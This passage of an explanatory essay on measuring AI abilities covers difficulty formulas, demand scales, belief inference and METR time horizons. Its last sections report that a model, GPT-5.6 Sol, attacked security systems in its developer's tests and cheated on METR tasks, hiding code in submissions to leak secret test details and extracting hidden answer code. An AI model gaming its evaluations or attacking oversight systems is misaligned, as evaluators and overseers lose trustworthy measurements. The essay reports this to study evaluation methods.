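The fourth row shows that "eight-digit sums" is too coarse a category, because the carries make such a difference. The last row predicts, from the formula, that a twelve-digit sum with two carries should be about as hard as an eight-digit sum with four, even if the tester has never tried twelve digits. If the model gets only 20% of such sums right, the formula is wrong, and the tester learns that something the formula leaves out makes long sums harder.

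This function has the same shape as Rasch's. The 6 corresponds to the ability, and the rest is a difficulty that anyone can calculate before testing a model. So the disagreement is much more about where the difficulties come from than about the statistics.

In a random sample, longer sums tend to have more carries, with about four in an eight-digit sum and about one in a two-digit sum. To estimate the weights of length and carries separately, a tester has to choose some long sums with few carries and some short ones with many. The straight-line formula is an assumption. Voudouris and colleagues expect that real response functions may have sharp drops, or features whose effects depend on one another, and extrapolation is risky if a sharp drop lies just outside the tested range.

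### Predicting responses to new questions

Unlike arithmetic, most tasks have no obvious features to count. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this with 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires, and a written guide to the levels of each. A language model used the guides to rate questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models on those questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

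They also trained a program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. It predicted better than programs that worked directly from the question's text. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of the program's training, which matter most for a claim about ability.

This method avoids the circularity because the ratings describe the questions, not the tested models' results. However, it doesn't fully meet the requirements of Voudouris and colleagues. It uses existing questions and doesn't vary one demand while keeping the others fixed, so a scale may predict failure without measuring what causes it.

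Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether some of a model's responses could predict others. They studied belief, which has less to do with difficulty than ability does, but they also had to ask whether one inferred number can account for many responses. They used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

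They asked a model 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. In three of the questions, the model had to estimate how probable the event was, either as a number or by choosing from five options. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Most of the decisions came with a rule, given as a probability above which to act, as the penalties for two kinds of mistake, or as the payoffs of a bet. A program then inferred a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, representing how strongly the model seemed to believe in the event.

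In one version of their method, the log odds that the model says yes are

α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of τ)

Here τ is the probability at which the instructions imply that the model should act, and the program estimates α and β. The formula is close to Rasch's, with belief in place of ability and the threshold in place of difficulty, except that the prompt fixes the threshold in advance. If a model has z = 0.6, τ = 1/3, α = 0 and β = 1, the difference in log odds is about 1.10, so the model says yes 75% of the time. If β is 5 instead, it says yes more than 99% of the time, which is close to following the rule strictly.

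Smolin and Wilder fitted their method on some of the cases and tested it on others. They inferred z from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, predictions also stayed accurate when the kind of instruction or the kind of case was absent from the cases used for fitting.

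These results support the view that the inferred number is more than an arbitrary summary, because a number that merely summarised one set of answers would not be expected to predict a different set. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have shown that models really have beliefs, and they say a sceptic could accept all their findings. The experiments also involved only yes-or-no facts and single decisions. They measured consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that consistently acted as if the wrong player were the werewolf would be just as predictable.

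The inferred state was also partly a property of the conversation. The researchers had two of the models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A tester who infers a state in one conversation can therefore predict later responses in that conversation better than responses in a new one.

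### How long a task takes people

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in less time.

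According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and a logistic curve then relates its success to the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, meaning it succeeds on half of the tasks of that length, and its log odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. It will succeed on 86% of one-hour tasks, 65% of four-hour tasks and 35% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon will be about 1.6 hours.

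The horizon avoids the circularity that worries Voudouris and colleagues, since task difficulty is measured by timing people, not by counting models' failures. But human time is a good measure of difficulty for models only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line assumption. Difficulty for the AI systems rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement in models could look like a sudden leap as their horizons move from 2 to 30 minutes.

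Other critics question whether the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are too artificial to support conclusions about it, and that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. He acknowledges that METR itself lists many of the ways its tasks differ from real work, including that a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on the horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that models can complete. He accepts that the horizon measures performance on the benchmark and objects mostly to extrapolating from it. In Bean and colleagues' terms, the horizon may be valid for tidy software tasks but a poor predictor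 for messier ones.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that often attacked the surrounding security systems in OpenAI's own tests. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

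| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first row follows METR's standard method. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

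Every row uses the same responses and the same human times, and only the response type differs. A response in which the model cheats doesn't count as "solves the task within the rules", but it does count as "gets the task marked as solved". Discarding the responses that involve cheating gives a conditional measure of how often the model solves a task when it doesn't cheat. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's step of setting aside outputs that weren't attempts at the task. The confidence intervals cover only the chance involved in sampling, so a tester can't use them to decide which of these to measure.

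Suppose that in 100 runs on long tasks, a model solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the runs with cheating (30 out of 60), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, the model would have solved only 30 if it couldn't do any of the 40 tasks it cheated on, and 70 if it could do all of them. The first and last rates are therefore the limits for its honest ability. Discarding gives the right figure only if the model was as likely to cheat on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't, which seems doubtful.

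When the aim is to find out whether the model can do software engineering, cheating is better seen as a propensity that obscures whether it can. Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate, because a model that cheated might still have been able to do the work. When the concern is security, the cheating may itself be evidence of an ability, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some skill. The best remedy is to fix the bugs and run the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, so a tester could vary those too.

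METR still had to reach a judgement about the model. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

METR has since revised its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and add in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more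 open-ended. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A program can't mark a task like that, so what counts as success now depends partly on the markers' judgement.
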